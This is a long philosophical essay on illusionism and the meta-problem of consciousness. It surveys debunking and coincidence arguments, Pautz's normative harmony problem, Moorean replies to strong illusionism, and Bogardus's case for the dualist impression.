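The robot sketch describes how a brain could produce the intuitions now, while an evolutionary account explains why there are brains that produce them. Chalmers wants both, and his sketch suggests an evolutionary account much like Graziano's. Selection would have favored a simple model of an animal's own states because it takes fewer resources than a detailed one, and the puzzlement would be a side effect that appeared once some animals could talk.

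Chalmers has less confidence in other kinds of historical explanation. In an early draft of his article, he mentions accounts that appeal to accidents of cultural history, such as the influence of Descartes, or to psychological needs, such as the fear of death or "our yearning to be special". He doubts that they go deep enough and expects an explanation based on good design to be more convincing. He is slightly more generous in the published article, where he accepts that culture and psychological drives help shape the intuitions but assumes that the intuitions have a deeper basis.

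This seems right about the yearning to be special. Such a yearning could explain why people like the idea that something in them is beyond physics, but not why they think this of experiences like seeing a red tomato or having a toothache. If people only wanted something to be proud of, their ability to reason or to keep promises would be a more obvious choice.

The debunking argument doesn't need natural selection, because a claim about what the brain is doing today is enough. According to Korman, debunking arguments all start from a claim about what does or doesn't explain our mental states. Suppose a machine assembled an exact copy of you this morning, molecule by molecule. The copy would have no evolutionary history of its own, but its brain would work like yours, and it would tell people, as you might, that its toothache was more than a brain process. If your brain's activity explains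 your remark without reference to consciousness, the copy's brain activity explains the copy's remark in the same way.

The debunker would also need an account of the brain, because an evolutionary account alone could still include consciousness among the causes of the intuitions, as Humphrey's seems to do.

The debunker can still appeal to evolution to answer a realist who says that selection made the brain processes behind these intuitions reliable, as it did eyesight. It is hard to see how an ancestor who wrongly took pain to be more than a brain process would have fared any worse than one who didn't, since both would have pulled their hands out of the fire. The evolutionary history therefore gives no reason to expect the intuition to be accurate, though the doubt about it comes from the brain-level explanation.

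### From unjustified to wrong

Some illusionists argue for the stronger conclusion that our beliefs about consciousness are false. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) does so using zombies, hypothetical beings that are physically just like us but feel nothing. A zombie would describe its toothache in the same words as you, with the same conviction. If so, Frankish argues, the words and the conviction are no evidence that anyone is conscious, and it is reasonable to regard our beliefs about consciousness as mistaken.

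The last step needs further support, because discounting the intuition as evidence only returns people to their prior, which isn't necessarily low. Frankish's other argument gives a reason for a low prior. He compares consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Scientists faced with an apparent case could revise physics to include psychic forces, look for a known force that explains it, or look for a trick. He thinks we should prefer the last two options to revising physics. In his view, consciousness is anomalous in a similar way, because it resists physical explanation and only the person who has it can detect it. Nobody can check their introspection by looking from another angle or using an instrument. He concludes that if there is any chance that introspection is misleading us, the simplest explanation is that it is.

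Resisting explanation is not a reliable sign of illusion, since chemists struggled for a long time to explain fermentation, which is real. Frankish's point about perspective is stronger, because anyone could watch grape juice ferment but nobody else can inspect your toothache. The psychokinesis comparison supports him less than it seems to. People are confident that spoon-benders use tricks partly because conjurers can show how to bend spoons, but Frankish accepts that illusionists still have to explain how introspection could produce an illusion as vivid as pain.

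Chalmers describes another route to the stronger conclusion:

1. Our intuitions about consciousness have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation and are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. Therefore they are not correct.

This coincidence argument doesn't depend on any claim about justification, which makes it harder for some realists to answer. They can reply to the debunking argument that a belief about your own pain doesn't get its justification from its causes. Chalmers has defended the view that you are directly acquainted with the pain, and that this justifies the belief whatever produced it. Even if he is right, your brain would still have made you say "I'm in pain" through processes that had nothing to do with the pain, and it would still be odd that you really were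 in pain. Chalmers has also argued that a belief about pain partly consists of the pain itself, so nobody could explain the belief without mentioning pain. That doesn't answer the coincidence argument either, because it is about intuitions, which in his sense are dispositions to say and judge certain things, and even zombies might have those.

Suppose an actor recorded 365 invented weather reports for a film, and a radio station now plays one every morning. A listener in a windowless room has no reason to trust the reports and good reason to think many are wrong, since all 365 being right would be an extraordinary coincidence. A listener with a window might see that the report is correct every day. That listener would be justified in believing a report of rain, but would still want to know how the recordings matched the weather, and would soon suspect that someone was looking outside before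 choosing the tape.

Illusionists think we know about our experience only through our brains' representations of it. Realists think we are also directly aware of the experience itself. If realists are right, they can reject the conclusion that our intuitions about consciousness are wrong, but they then have a reason to doubt that those intuitions are independent of consciousness. Chalmers thinks the coincidence argument gives realists a strong reason to tie consciousness as closely as they can to the processes that produce our intuitions about it.

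### Yudkowsky and the epiphenomenalist

The argument puts the most pressure on epiphenomenalists, who believe that the brain produces consciousness but that consciousness has no effects. On their view, the brain activity that produces your toothache also makes you groan, call the dentist and say that your tooth hurts, and the ache itself causes none of this.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked epiphenomenalism in a 2008 essay on zombies. Descartes thought that the mind controls what the body says, so on his view a body without a mind could not hold a conversation or write philosophy. But an epiphenomenalist has to say that a zombie would write the same books about consciousness as its conscious twin. Yudkowsky applied this to Chalmers, whose theory he took to be epiphenomenalist. On that theory, physical processes alone make Chalmers's fingers type, so he would have written the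 same papers if he had felt nothing. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky says that the theory implies the papers "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle".

An epiphenomenalist can reply that no miracle is involved, because a law of nature links each kind of brain activity to a kind of experience. Given the law, people who say they are in pain will always be in pain. In a later essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky answers that the law itself needs explaining. The epiphenomenalist has to assume that there is an inner world of experience, that the outer, physical world contains bodies that talk about experience for no good reason, and that the talk matches the experience. The third assumption doesn't follow from the other two. He accepts that "miraculous" was a bad word for this, since philosophers use it for violations of natural law and he meant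 an unexplained improbability.

Every theory has to leave something unexplained, and physicists also accept basic laws that they can't explain. As Chalmers says, there is arguably some luck in any belief that depends on laws of nature. But the epiphenomenalist's laws, unlike the law of gravity, look as though someone had chosen them to make human remarks come out true, and that seems to be the strongest part of Yudkowsky's charge.

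Realists who think consciousness has effects avoid the strongest version of the argument. Chalmers believes most of them still face a weaker version, because the way brain processes are organized seems enough to explain our conviction that we are conscious, whatever carries those processes out. It can then seem lucky that consciousness carries them out, rather than something that feels nothing.

### When is the match lucky?

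Chalmers suggests that the sense of luck remains as long as the processes behind our intuitions could have occurred without consciousness. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, argues that this possibility is not enough to create a problem.

His example is a physicalist who holds an identity theory, on which each kind of experience is a kind of biological state. Pain, for instance, is a certain state of carbon-based nerve cells. If silicon creatures had evolved instead of us and their brains performed exactly the same computations, they would say everything we say about pain. According to the identity theorist, they would not be conscious because they would lack these biological states, so the same computations can occur without consciousness.

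Yet the identity theorist need not think we are lucky. The silicon creatures have states that do everything our pains do, and they have reliable beliefs about those states, just as we do about ours. Pautz thinks the identity theorist should add that our states are no more valuable than theirs and no better as a source of knowledge. The fact that our computations go with consciousness is then just the fact that we are made of carbon, which is no more remarkable than our rivers containing water instead of some other liquid that looks and tastes like it.

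The example shows, as Pautz needs it to, that luck doesn't follow from the bare possibility Chalmers describes. But it works only for someone who accepts that the difference between being conscious and not being conscious can be trivial. Many people would say that the most important thing to know about the silicon creatures is whether they feel pain. Pautz himself rejects the identity theory.

### Why do oranges taste good?

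Pautz thinks there is a more serious problem nearby, which he calls the normative harmony problem. It arises for anyone who accepts three assumptions:

- *Distinctness*: experiences are not the same thing as physical states of the brain or as the functions those states perform.
- *Essential normative significance*: experiences give people reasons by their very nature. It is part of what pain is that you have a reason to want it to stop, and seeming to see something red and round gives you a reason to believe that something red and round is there.
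- *Causal closure*: physical causes are sufficient for everything the body does.

Eating an orange produces brain activity that makes you eat more, accompanied by a sweet, pleasant taste that gives you a reason to continue. Eating rotten meat produces different brain activity that makes you spit it out, accompanied by a disgusting taste that gives you a reason to stop. In both cases, your brain makes you do what your experience gives you a reason to do.

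If experiences are distinct from brain activity, however, the laws linking the two could have been different, so that oranges tasted like rotten meat and rotten meat tasted like oranges. Because physical causes are sufficient for behavior, nobody would act differently. People would gobble up oranges that tasted disgusting to them and tell their friends how delicious they were. Pautz also imagines laws that link every brain state to the same experience, a feeling all over the body like being in a tepid pool. People would still choose ripe fruit, sort paint samples by color and argue about films while feeling only this.

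We take it for granted that the actual laws link the brain state that makes you withdraw your hand from a fire to an experience that gives you a reason to withdraw it, and that they do the same for hunger, color and everything else. Pautz asks what could explain such a regular match, other than an intelligent designer.

If the three assumptions are true, natural selection can't explain why ripe fruit tastes good to us. It can explain why our ancestors' brains made them eat ripe fruit and avoid rotten meat, because those who did so left more descendants. But under these assumptions, ancestors to whom ripe fruit tasted disgusting would have eaten just as much of it and left just as many descendants.

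It is hard to say how improbable the match is. If the laws had assigned a pleasant or an unpleasant taste to each of ten foods at random, the chance that all ten would fit people's behavior would have been one in 1,024. But Pautz supposes that the laws are systematic, so a single rule might settle all ten cases. If the only possible rules were the actual one and its reverse, the chance of a match would be one in two. The tepid world shows that other rules are conceivable, but nobody knows how to count them or how likely each would have been. Still, a theory with these assumptions leaves a striking pattern unexplained, and Pautz thinks this should lower our confidence in the theory.

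Epiphenomenalists accept all three assumptions, and so do some physicalists, who say that experiences are distinct from brain states but guaranteed by them, so oranges could not taste rotten to people with brains like ours. On this physicalist view, the processes that explain our intuitions could not have occurred without consciousness. The harmony is still unexplained, because knowing that brain states and experiences could not have been paired differently doesn't tell us why they are paired so fittingly. Pautz concludes that the possibility of the processes occurring without consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a serious coincidence.

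The problem disappears if one of the assumptions is false. Identity theorists can say that a bad taste is simply a brain state that we tend to avoid, so it is no surprise that we avoid it. Dualists who believe that the mind acts on the body can say that we eat oranges because they taste good. Pautz does not accept the identity theorist's answer because he finds it obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves, not just because people tend to avoid them.

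Pautz isn't sure that strong illusionists can escape the argument by denying that there are any experiences for our behavior to match. They still have to say that people have the illusion of pain. If that illusion by its nature gives people a reason to avoid it, illusionists have to explain why the brain state that produces it also makes people pull away. They can deny that the illusion gives anyone a reason in this way, but then they have to say what is bad about seeming to be in agony.

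Pautz also doubts that illusionists can explain how the illusion is possible. People can imagine a unicorn, though none has ever existed, because they can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn. He thinks being conscious of red has no simpler parts from which someone could build the idea. If nobody has ever been conscious of red, it is unclear how anyone's brain could represent them as conscious of red. Illusionists could point to Chalmers's robot, which represents redness as a simple quality because that is a convenient way to keep track of surfaces. Pautz would answer that no account of the robot's circuits explains how they come to represent *that* quality.

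## How do defenders of consciousness reply?

Realists can resist the debunking argument by denying that our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation independent of consciousness, or by denying that such an explanation would make those beliefs unjustified. Chalmers has done both. In 1996 he appealed to acquaintance with experience, and in 2003 to the idea that a belief about pain contains the pain. In 2018 he still thought that either reply blocked the argument, but he admitted to some remaining discomfort and had come to favor views on which consciousness helps cause what people say about it. He answered the 39 commentaries on his 2018 article in three papers, including *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (2020) and *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

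### Beliefs with experiences inside them

Suppose you are in a dentist's chair and think "this hurts". On Chalmers's 2003 view, that belief partly consists of the pain you are attending to, much as a quotation contains the word it mentions. Your belief that your neighbor's tooth hurts contains no pain. If Chalmers is right, an explanation that left out the pain would leave out part of your belief. Brain processes might still explain your disposition to say "this hurts", but Chalmers thinks that only beliefs, not such dispositions, can be justified or unjustified.

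Balog uses the same idea to argue that strong illusionism is false. Strong illusionists think people apply the concept of pain to themselves even though nobody has any pain, which requires that the concept can occur without the pain. Balog thinks it can't, at least when people are attending to what they feel, because they form the concept by attending to the pain. She compares this to reflecting on a thought. If you reflect on your thought that new intelligent species might evolve, you can't be mistaken about whether you are thinking that or something about maple syrup, because the thought is part of your reflection.

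An illusionist can accept that your belief contains something but deny that it contains a feeling. Suppose a museum glues a label reading "this Roman coin" to a coin. Since the label is attached to a coin, there must be a coin, but it may be a modern forgery. In the same way, you may be attending to a state of your brain and wrongly taking it to have a felt quality.

Balog would answer that anything that feels painful is painful, whereas a coin can look Roman and be a forgery. Illusionists agree that anything that felt painful would be painful, but they deny that anything does feel painful. They say that people only judge that it does.

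Chalmers rejects illusionism but thinks the strong version is at least coherent. Many people believe that they see everything in front of them in sharp detail, although they see only a small central area that way. This mistake requires only a false judgment, not an experience of sharp detail at the edges. Strong illusionists say we make the same kind of mistake about all experience, falsely judging that we have it.

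So Balog's argument succeeds only if seeming to be in pain is itself a feeling. She has a good reason for thinking so, since it seems that way to anyone with a toothache, but illusionists distrust that kind of evidence. She also points out that illusionists need to explain why our experiences seem to be contained in our awareness of them.

### Knowing an experience directly

You infer your neighbor's pain from her wince, so if you learned that she winces out of habit, you would lose your reason for believing she is in pain. According to Chalmers, you are acquainted with your own pain rather than inferring it from such evidence, and the pain itself justifies your belief. On this view, your belief would still be justified if you learned that brain processes would have produced it without the pain.

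Like Chalmers, Pautz is convinced that he has experiences, but he doubts that acquaintance with them can make anyone certain of it. He imagines creatures who are acquainted with the redness of a tomato as directly as we are with our pains. If they heard strong but misleading arguments that nothing has a color, they should become less sure that the tomato was red. Acquaintance can therefore justify a belief without protecting it from every counterargument.

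Pautz considers another explanation of the certainty, that every truth about your own experience is automatically part of your evidence. But then you would be completely justified in believing some very obscure truths, such as exactly how many times louder one sound seems than another. He suggests that we may simply be certain that we are conscious, with no explanation of how.

*Not Disillusioned* (Frankish 2016) describes a different problem, raised by Dennett. People can look for a long time at an image that keeps changing color, with a brief blank between changes, without noticing the changes. Suppose this happened to you. If your experience changed each time without your noticing, you can be ignorant of your own experience. If it changed only when you noticed, your experience seems to be a product of your judgments. If you can't say which, it isn't clear what could settle the question.

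Balog responds to such cases by claiming certainty only about experiences that people are attending to at the time. This is reasonable, since someone who misses a change of color may not have been attending to that color, but a realist who accepts the restriction is certain of much less.

Some critics doubt even this much. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, argues that if infallible introspection is defined strongly enough to rule out illusionism, it becomes doubtful that introspection is infallible in that sense. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that realism is incoherent and that illusionism is therefore probably true.

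If people are acquainted with their pains, they have a reason to believe in them that no account of brain processes removes. Realists could be justified in this way, but illusionists deny that anyone has such acquaintance, so the reply gives them no reason to agree.

### What "independent" means

A neuroscientist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing activity in your eyes and brain, without mentioning a table. The same activity could occur without a table if someone stimulated your nerves in the right way. You still have no reason to stop believing in the table, because the activity began when light bounced off it.

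Chalmers uses this example to separate several possible meanings of "independent" in the debunking argument. An explanation may be independent of a thing because it doesn't mention the thing, or because everything it describes could have happened without the thing. The explanation of your belief in the table is independent of the table in both ways, and neither discredits the belief. The belief is discredited only if the table did not help cause it and is not part of anything the explanation describes.

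Like the explanation of the chess program's move, a complete account of the brain processes behind our beliefs about consciousness could leave out something that helps to produce them. Chalmers concludes that the argument's first premise is true only if "independent" has a weak meaning, and its second premise is plausible only if the word has a strong one.

Debunkers can try to close this gap by appealing to causal closure, the claim that physical causes are sufficient for everything the brain does. If that is true and consciousness isn't physical, consciousness seems to have nothing left to cause in the brain. Epiphenomenalists accept both premises, so the example of the table doesn't help them, though it does help realists who think pain is a brain process.

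The table example may also make our knowledge of consciousness look more secure than it is. If someone carried the table away while you watched, you would stop believing it was there. Nobody can run the same test on consciousness by removing it, leaving the rest of the brain working normally, and seeing whether the person still claims to be conscious.

### Maria the treasurer

An account like Chalmers's robot sketch describes roles, such as making information about a tomato available for speech and reasoning. Realizationism is the view that in humans, conscious experience fills, or "realizes", at least some of these roles. Similarly, a club's rules might say that the treasurer collects the dues and pays the bills. If Maria is the treasurer and pays the electricity bill, the rules explain why it got paid even though they don't mention her.

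Realizationists can deny either premise of the debunking argument, depending on what "independent" means. If it means that consciousness has no causal role, they deny the first premise, because they think consciousness helps cause our beliefs about it. If it means only that the explanation doesn't mention consciousness, they can accept the first premise and deny the second, since an explanation of our beliefs about tables could also leave out tables without giving us reason to doubt that they exist.

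Realizationists disagree about how consciousness could do this work:

- Some physicalists say that consciousness is a biological process that carries out the brain's computations.
- Interactionist dualists say that a nonphysical consciousness acts on the brain, so they have to reject causal closure.
- Some panpsychists, who think that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter, say that physics describes what matter does and that consciousness is part of what matter is.

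Each view has difficulties. Interactionism requires brain events that physical causes don't fully explain. Panpsychists must explain how tiny consciousnesses combine into one human consciousness, and how the combination leads someone to complain of a toothache. Chalmers admits that on any of these views it is hard to see how consciousness could play exactly the role required.

Even if one of them is right, some of the coincidence may remain. Suppose a club's treasurers all sign checks with the same rubber stamp. A check stamped by Maria would look the same if Tom were treasurer, so it gives you no reason to think that Maria has the job, although there would be no check if the post were vacant. Similarly, a realizationist can say that we would stop talking about consciousness if it vanished and nothing took its place. But if something without feelings could have done the same work, we would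 have talked about consciousness in the same way.

Chalmers mentions one way to rule this out, based on the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's idea that experiences inherently have causal powers. Pain, for example, would by its nature make a creature try to escape it. On a strong version of the view, only experiences could have those powers. Pautz thinks Chalmers can't consistently say this, since we can conceive of something without feelings filling the same roles, and Chalmers usually treats what we can conceive as a guide to what is possible.

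Ben White (not the White who discussed Tom's baby) thinks realists don't need such a strong claim. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* (2021), he says they can allow that an alien or a future machine might say everything we say about consciousness without having any. They need only make a plausible case that some reports, such as ours, come from experience. He is right that the possibility of a substitute is no evidence that one exists. But to decide how lucky we are, we would have to know how likely it was that something without feelings would fill these roles, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

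### "People sometimes feel pain"

Chalmers's main argument against strong illusionism is that people sometimes feel pain, but if strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain, so strong illusionism is false. The argument is Moorean because it has the same form as Moore's reply to skeptics who deny that he can know he has hands.

Illusionists sometimes try to avoid the second premise by saying that people do feel pain, in the sense that their brains register damage and make them try to avoid it. Chalmers replies that it seems obvious that pain *hurts*, and illusionists deny this. He thinks a strong illusionist should admit to denying something that seems obvious and explain why it is false.

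Illusionists can explain why it seems obvious that people feel pain by saying that brains like ours would find this obvious even if it were false. Chalmers accepts that illusionists predict this, so he offers as evidence the fact that people feel pain, not the fact that it seems obvious. Illusionists object that this assumes what they deny. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar replies that it doesn't, because someone can know that they are in pain without first deciding whether illusionism is true, just as Moore can know that he has hands without first refuting the skeptic.

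François Kammerer, in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that the first premise doesn't have the support it needs. As Loginov (2024) explains in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, Kammerer holds that common sense can defeat a purely philosophical argument, such as the skeptic's, but not a scientific one. Nobody can refute the theory of relativity by saying that two distant events obviously either happen at the same time or don't. Kammerer thinks the case for illusionism is partly scientific, so realists need "super-Moorean" certainty, his term for being more certain about pain than Moore is about his hands.

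Many realists do claim to be that certain. Illusionists can then try to explain why people would feel this special certainty even if they had no pains. A realist might reply that they are equally certain that their certainty is special, and the illusionist can try to explain that too. Kammerer thinks that after a few rounds the realist can no longer appeal to common sense, because nobody has a strong everyday conviction about their certainty about their certainty. The realist has to rely on a disputed theory instead, such as the theory that we are acquainted with our experiences. If that theory implies that illusionism is false, the realist has assumed the conclusion.

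Loginov doubts the comparison with relativity. Observers later confirmed Einstein's predictions, and his theory became part of a large body of successful research. Loginov thinks illusionists have nothing comparable, so it isn't clear that ordinary certainty is too weak to resist them. But he still thinks Chalmers's argument fails, because in his view common sense includes the belief that people feel pain but not the philosophical claim that phenomenal consciousness exists.

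Realists could also reject Kammerer's regress because people know many things without being able to prove that they know them. A child with a grazed knee knows that it hurts without having a view about certainty. But this answer isn't enough once somebody has given a reason to distrust the belief. Someone who learns they have swallowed Jaquet's imaginary pill, which makes people certain that they have hands, can't rely on that certainty. Illusionists think we have all learned something similar about our certainty that we feel pain, but their case against the first premise still depends largely on an explanation of that certainty that they haven't finished.

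Some resistance to illusionism may also have nothing to do with evidence. Balog thinks that people's moral concern for one another would suffer if they came to believe that nobody has feelings. Frankish suspects that such worries make people unwilling to question the intuition, though he considers the worries mistaken.

### Representing a quality that nobody has met

Pautz doubts that illusionists can explain how people represent a simple quality such as red if nobody has ever been conscious of it. Balog adds a dilemma for illusionists. If our concepts of experiences refer to real qualities that nothing has, it is a mystery how brains came to pick out so many of them. If the concepts refer to nothing at all, everything we say about how things feel is meaningless, which doesn't seem true.

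Frankish has suggested that such a concept might get its content from its role in a person's thinking, including its connections with other concepts and with behavior. A computer game can have a quantity called "magic" that players spend on spells. Magic isn't a combination of simpler quantities and nothing in the world has it, but players understand it because they know what it does in the game. Balog thinks Frankish's suggestion is too vague to count as an explanation. The game example shows part of what is missing. Players know how magic works but not what being full of it would feel like, whereas a person with a toothache seems to know exactly what the toothache feels like.

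Frankish's second answer uses the wooden object that looks like an impossible triangle from one side. Someone who thinks of these objects as impossible triangles is badly wrong about them, but could still use the idea to pick them out reliably. Similarly, our concepts of experiences may pick out real brain states, or real properties of surfaces, while badly misrepresenting them.

This shows that a very inaccurate concept can be useful. But it doesn't fully answer Pautz, because an impossible triangle is made of ordinary sides and corners, arranged in a way that can't exist. Illusionists still need an example of someone representing a simple quality that nobody has ever encountered, and realists need a reason to think that a brain can represent a simple quality only if someone has encountered it.

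### Can experience be physical after all?

Illusionists would have less reason to deny that people feel pain if pain could be physical. Many of them accept the steps of the best-known argument that it can't be:

1. We can coherently conceive of zombies.
2. If we can coherently conceive of something, it is possible.
3. If zombies are possible and people are conscious, physicalism is false.

Dualists add that people are conscious and conclude that physicalism is false, while illusionists add that physicalism is true and conclude that people are not conscious. Balog, a physicalist and a realist about consciousness, rejects the second step.

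A reader who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can imagine Twain surviving Clemens. That's impossible, but the reader doesn't realize they are thinking of one man in two ways. Balog thinks we make a similar mistake about pain and the brain. When you attend to a pain, your concept of it contains the pain, unlike the concepts you use when you read about nerve cells. So no amount of reading will make the two ways of thinking seem to be about the same thing, even if they are. If this is right, the apparent gap between pain and the brain is in our concepts and gives us no reason to deny either physicalism or consciousness.

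Ben White reports that Chalmers and Frankish have both objected that physicalists can't describe these concepts in a way that is both easy to explain physically and able to explain why consciousness puzzles us so much. Balog has replied to this objection elsewhere. She accepts that evidence and common sense don't favor physicalist realism over a dualism in which consciousness has no effects. She claims only that both views do better than illusionism.

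### Why the things that hurt us are mostly bad for us

In 1879 the philosopher and psychologist William James argued that natural selection could explain why pleasant things are mostly good for us and painful things mostly bad. If feelings affect behavior, animals that enjoyed being burned would have stayed near fires and died, while animals that enjoyed food would have eaten and left descendants. James took this match between feelings and needs as evidence that feelings have effects.

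Epiphenomenalists can't accept this explanation, because they think feelings have no effects for selection to act on. They still face Pautz's normative harmony problem.

*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) describes a related argument that the philosopher Jonathan Birch takes from James, that we are unlikely to have evolved a complex trait that does nothing. Nichols and Grantham developed this idea in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) because they thought it was too hard to show directly what consciousness does. For example, people with blindsight can respond to objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, but they don't reach for a glass of water there unprompted. This might show that conscious sight is needed to start an action. But the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that these patients also lack information about the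 objects that they can use for reasoning and decisions, which would explain their behavior equally well.

Nichols and Grantham argue from the complexity of consciousness, without first settling what it does. Biologists infer from the eye's many coordinated parts that it is an adaptation, because chance is very unlikely to assemble such an organ and a useless one would decay over time. Studies of patients with brain damage suggest that consciousness is also structurally complex. If this complexity shows that consciousness is an adaptation, it must have some effect on survival and reproduction, so epiphenomenalism is false.

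An epiphenomenalist can answer that if selection built a complicated brain, and each brain process produced its own kind of feeling, the feelings would be as complicated as the processes, just as a complicated bicycle casts a complicated shadow. Frank Jackson compared consciousness to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The weight is a burden, but it evolved because selection favored warm coats, and warm coats are heavy. The philosopher William Robinson has also argued that epiphenomenalism is compatible with evolution. Jackson's comparison answers the objection that a useless trait couldn't have evolved, but it doesn't explain why the feelings *fit* the behavior, since the coat's weight doesn't have to match anything.

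Giving feelings causal power doesn't fully explain the fit either. In a world where laws of nature made creatures pursue whatever caused them agony and avoid whatever caused them delight, selection would favor animals that felt agony when they ate ripe fruit, because the agony would keep them eating. These animals would thrive while suffering at every meal. So James's explanation assumes that pleasure attracts and pain repels, and selection can't explain why that is so.

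Interactionists could answer with Mørch's idea that pain repels by its nature, which would make the world of agonizing fruit impossible. According to Pautz, they might also say that our behavior responds to the reasons that our experiences give us. If either claim is true, causal power and selection together explain the fit. Otherwise, James has replaced the unexplained match between brain states and feelings with an unexplained match between feelings and what they make us do.

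James's argument also helps only in disputes among people who already believe in feelings. An illusionist can say that selection gave us brains that represent burns as bad, and that no feeling corresponds to the representation. Even for a realist, the argument gives much more support to the belief that pain affects what we do than to the belief that pain is nonphysical, since being right about what pain is made of would not have helped our ancestors.

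### When every side can explain the same words

Chalmers hopes that explaining why people say that consciousness is puzzling will help to explain consciousness. Ben White doubts it, because each of the three main positions can explain what people say:

- Dualists can say that a nonphysical consciousness accompanies or carries out the brain processes that make us say it.
- Physicalist realists can say that consciousness is one of those processes and that we misdescribe it.
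- Strong illusionists can say that the processes represent a consciousness that doesn't exist.

To decide which explanation is correct for a particular person, we would already have to know whether that person had nonphysical experiences, physical ones or none. We could reject a theory that can't explain our remarks about consciousness at all, but Ben White thinks each of the three positions has at least one version that can.

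Chalmers objects that physicalist realists still need to explain why anything feels like something. Ben White answers that their explanation of our remarks about consciousness could be correct even if that question remained unanswered. Frankish objects that once physicalist realists deny that experiences are private and indescribable, they have nothing left to call an experience. Ben White replies that they can point to the same thing as everyone else, such as *that* smell of coffee, and disagree only about its nature.

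On this view, a debunker can't refute realism by showing that a purely physical process could have produced our remarks. If our remarks are equally likely on all three positions, they don't make any of them more or less probable.

This concedes part of the debunkers' case, because realists can no longer cite the remarks as evidence for consciousness. Ben White says that realists have other evidence, including introspection and the lack of an agreed physical account of experience. The lack of an account is weak evidence, since vitalists made a similar argument about life before biologists explained it in physical terms. Introspection is much stronger evidence if it gives people access to their experiences, but it is worth very little if it only produces more judgments for brain science to explain.

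## Which beliefs about consciousness are most exposed?

A woman with a toothache believes that she is in pain. She may also believe that her pain is something more than activity in her brain, and that no robot could ever feel it. If she gave up either of the last two beliefs, her tooth would still hurt. She has different grounds for each belief, so an argument against one may not weaken the others.

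A person with a toothache believes she is in pain because she is attending to how her tooth feels. She believes the pain is not physical because, when she compares it with what she knows about brains, the two seem to her like different things. She can't attend to a robot's feelings, or notice that it has none, so she has to judge whether it has any from how it behaves, what it is made of and why somebody built it.

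### A toothache

Natural selection gives someone with a toothache no reason to doubt that something is wrong with her tooth. Ancestors who often felt sure they were hurt when they weren't would have wasted effort, and those who failed to notice a burn would have come to harm. So her belief probably tracks a state of her body and brain that registers damage and makes her protect the tooth. Illusionists also accept that her belief tracks such a state.

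They deny only that the state feels like anything. Evolution gives her much less support on that point, because selection would have favored any state that made her ancestors protect their teeth, whether or not they felt it. But if she is directly acquainted with the toothache, as some realists think, that acquaintance supports her belief however her brain came to produce it. If she isn't, her certainty is just another judgment her brain makes, and an explanation of it that left out feeling would discredit it. To threaten her belief, a debunker therefore has to show that she isn't directly acquainted with the toothache.

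She can keep the belief that she is in pain and give up the belief that pain is not physical, as most physicalists do.

### The impression that pain is not physical

Bogardus (2012), in *Undefeated dualism*, argues that most of us have a good reason to be dualists and that nobody has defeated that reason. He asks readers to imagine that they are in severe pain and have a device that shows them their own brain in perfect detail. They attend to what hurts and call it "this", then find the brain state that physicalists think it is and call it "that". Many people find it obvious that this is not the same thing as that, and that one could occur without the other. The second claim is stronger, because two things can be different even if they always occur together. For example, having three sides and having three angles are different properties of a triangle, although no triangle could have one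 without the other.

Many physicalists share the impression. The philosopher David Papineau writes that people find it "almost impossible to free ourselves from the dualist thought". Dennett admitted that it does seem as if his conscious thoughts can't be events in his brain. Peter van Inwagen says that it looks to him as if a collection of molecules could not feel pain, "except for the fact that it does". Bogardus thinks the impression even led some philosophers to deny that there are any mental processes, because they were sure that everything is physical and thoughts seemed too different from physical processes to be physical.

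Philosophers often treat such impressions as evidence. Many once defined knowledge as justified true belief. But someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the one moment it is right has a justified true belief about the time, and it seems obvious that this person doesn't know the time. Most philosophers gave up the definition because of cases like this. Bogardus asks them to treat the dualist impression the same way. He argues that it justifies people in believing dualism unless they have a defeater, and that without one they *ought* to believe it.

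### The proposed defeaters

Bogardus tests each proposed undercutting defeater by asking whether that kind of consideration would generally require people to lower their confidence.

One proposal is that our impressions of what is possible have a bad record. People can seem to imagine water that isn't H2O, although water is H2O and could not have been anything else. One reply is that they are imagining something possible, another liquid that fills lakes and looks like water, but describing it wrongly. On this view, their mistake is about what the word "water" refers to, so it is no reason to distrust impressions of what is possible.

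Another explanation of dualist belief is that dualists make a mistake in reasoning. Antoine Arnauld suggested that Descartes had failed to see that his mind could not exist without matter, and had mistaken this for seeing that it could. David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that people go from not being aware that their mental images are brain processes to thinking they are aware that the images are not brain processes. Bogardus replies that the mere possibility of such a mistake is no reason for doubt. If somebody told you that you had merely failed to see that the Prime Minister is a prime number, you would be right to ignore them. And if the possibility of a mistake were a reason for doubt, it would also be a reason to doubt Armstrong's own sense that this inference is a fallacy.

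A proposal from psychology has more evidence behind it. Fiala, Arico and Nichols argued in 2011 that people have two systems for judging whether something has a mind. A fast, automatic one responds to simple cues, such as eyes, movement and apparent reactions to what others do. A slow one reasons from what the person knows. Someone who studies neuroscience may reason that a certain brain state is a pain, but gray matter has no eyes and doesn't move, so the fast system doesn't respond and the person has no gut feeling that the brain state is a pain. Bogardus answers that crooked floorboards don't trigger the fast system either. If the absence of a gut feeling cast doubt on our judgment that pain isn't a brain state, it would also cast doubt on our judgment that pain isn't the same thing as having crooked floorboards.

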